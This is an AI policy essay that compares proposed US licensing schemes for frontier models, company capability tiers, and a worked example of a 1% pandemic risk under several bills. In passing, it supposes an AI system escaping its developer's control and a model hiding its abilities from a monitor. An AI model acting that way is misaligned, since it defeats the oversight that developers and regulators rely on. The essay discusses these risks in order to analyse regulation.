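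Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies rather than models, argued that the government had in effect created a licensing system without publishing its requirements. Ball was not an obvious critic, since he had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025 before joining the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

He seems to be right about the export controls, since they are a licensing system in which a company needs the Commerce Department's permission to send a controlled item abroad. The case of GPT-5.6 is less clear, because OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request. But a developer has good reason to agree when the government buys its products and can restrict its exports.

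Officials can say in their defence that Congress had given them no better tool, which is a reason to pass a law. They can also say that publishing exactly what a model must not be able to do might help people who want to misuse it. That justifies keeping some test questions secret, but not withholding the deadline, the general standard or the right of appeal. Without those, a developer can't tell which safeguards would get its model released, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are treating competitors equally.

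A later plan would create a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA in effect issues licences. A brokerage must join before it deals with the public, its brokers must pass exams, and FINRA can expel them. A close copy for AI would therefore license companies, and perhaps some of their staff, instead of individual models. It could hire experts at industry salaries, which a government agency often can't. But the industry funds FINRA, and a handful of AI companies would have much more influence over such a body than thousands of brokerages have over FINRA.

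The FRONTIER Act would limit actions like those of June. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Oddly, an official who cited a more distant danger could still use export controls, if export law allowed it, without following the bill's procedure.

In late September, the heads of the leading companies signed an accord with Trump that relies on internal and external auditors. AP describes it as voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

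### The closest bill to a licence

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make government review compulsory. Their American AI Security Act would require a developer to give the NSA access to a new or substantially modified model before releasing it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model and could take another 30. In general, the developer could then release the model only if it followed the agency's recommendations.

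Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. This argument applies well to weapons-related tests that depend on classified information, but it is weaker for other dangers, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control, about which the NSA may know no more than outside researchers do.

If the government misses its deadline, the developer may release the model. The bill therefore falls short of a licence, which would keep the ban in place until the regulator acted. If the NSA has enough staff to examine every model within 60 days, it would have nearly the power of a licensing authority, but a long queue would leave it with very little.

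The review is also only coarsely graded, since every covered model goes through the same process and the grading comes from the agency's final recommendation. The bill covers only release, so a developer could train a dangerous model and use it internally without a review.

According to Crowell & Moring, US Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. A ban that ends when the developer meets certain conditions can become a licensing requirement if an official has to confirm that the conditions are met.

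### Company tiers

The leading developers' own rules already require stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main levels. A model reaches "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches "Critical" if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards during development too. The two levels roughly correspond to a licence for release and a licence for training.

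On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It still released a version that refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. Only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). This is very close to licensing both a single capability and its users.

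Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2), which could do much more damage. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it judged that the model hadn't crossed CB-2. That judgement may well have been correct, but the difference between giving experts significant help and enabling them to make a novel weapon is hard to measure, and Anthropic had to make the decision when it had a finished model to sell.

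The export controls on Mythos 5 showed that a developer's own tiers can't protect it from a government that applies a different standard. This is one reason companies might prefer a licensing law to the present arrangement.

Like licences, these rules tie permission to capability and can hold back a release. The main difference is who enforces them. If OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough, nobody outside the company can appeal, and if it breaks its rules, only laws such as California's can penalise it. A company can also change its own rules. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. If a company holds back a model on its own, a rival may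 release a similar one a month later. A licensing law would remove much of that problem at home by binding the rival as well.

Like the older policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, neither company's thresholds include a probability.

### A 1% chance of a million deaths

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that has a 1% chance, over the next five years, of enabling someone to cause a pandemic that kills a million people. Suppose also that everyone accepts the 1% figure, although such estimates are very unreliable. Some people in the industry have given far higher numbers for less specific disasters. AP reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4.

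1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 expected deaths

A million deaths is 20,000 times the minimum death toll in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, so it is clearly severe enough to meet both thresholds. Whether anyone could act depends on the probability and timing.

In California, New York and Illinois, the developer could release the model as long as it published the required documents and followed its own framework. If the framework prohibited the release and the developer went ahead anyway, the state could fine the developer. If the framework set no limit on probability, releasing the model with a 1% chance of harm might not break any rule.

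Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary of homeland security couldn't order a shutdown yet, because no covered incident has occurred. One might occur early, for example if the model hid its abilities from a monitor. But if a terrorist asks the model for help and gets it, the first covered incident could be a pandemic.

The European Commission would have more freedom, because it only has to show that its evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern, not that the harm is close. A 1% chance of a million deaths would surely qualify. The Commission could have the model withdrawn from the European market but couldn't prevent its release elsewhere, and withdrawal would achieve little if the developer had published the weights.

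The NSA could also act under the American AI Security Act, and could do so before release. It would examine whether the model can help with biological weapons, without needing to show when someone would use one. It might recommend safeguards that greatly reduced the 1%. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to halt a model that would probably never kill anyone, which would be difficult even if the judge accepted every number.

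The FRONTIER Act would lead to two results. If the developer is in the largest tier, its verifier has to compare the risk with the model's benefits. The bill sets no value for a life, but at $10 million per expected death, the figure used for the power station, the risk would cost $100 billion.

10,000 × $10 million = $100 billion

A developer could plausibly claim that a leading model would bring more than $100 billion in benefits over five years by speeding up medical research and saving people's time. So the model might pass even with a 1% chance of causing one of the worst disasters in modern history. A verifier that gave extra weight to catastrophes would probably fail it, but the standard doesn't require verifiers to add that weight.

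**Is the risk imminent?** If the model failed, or the commerce secretary disagreed with the verifier, the next issue would be whether the secretary could issue an emergency order. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this means the risk has to be present, but the harm can come later. The 1% chance of disaster exists as soon as people can use the model, so the secretary could act that day, even though a disaster that will probably never happen, and might be five years away if it does, isn't imminent in ordinary English.

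Courts usually follow Congress's definition of a word, even if it departs from ordinary usage. The developer would reply that this reading makes the word "imminent" redundant, since any risk that exists is present. Judges try to avoid interpretations that make a word redundant. The rest of the bill also supports the developer. A verifier has to refer a failing model to the secretary only when the failure poses an *imminent* catastrophic risk, which implies that some catastrophic risks are not imminent. And since 2024, American judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law.

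The developer could also argue that a 1% risk is not "material", which the bill requires it to be, but this argument is weaker. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell their shareholders, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts took the same approach here, a 1% chance of a million deaths would be material, while a 1% chance of 51 deaths might not be.

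Even if the secretary won on both points, a 90-day order is a poor fit for a five-year risk. Keeping the model off the market would take about 20 consecutive orders, each with a new finding. If the danger were spread evenly over the five years, the chance of a pandemic during any one order would be about 1 in 2,000. A new secretary, or the same one under pressure from the industry, could let the restriction lapse by not issuing the next order.

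The narrower reading of "imminent" seems more likely to prevail, so a secretary who acted on the 1% would risk losing in court. Congress could settle this by specifying whether the harm or the risk must be imminent. It could also make the test depend on how soon the last chance to prevent the harm will pass. If the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow, the secretary has to decide before then, even if the pandemic may be five years away.
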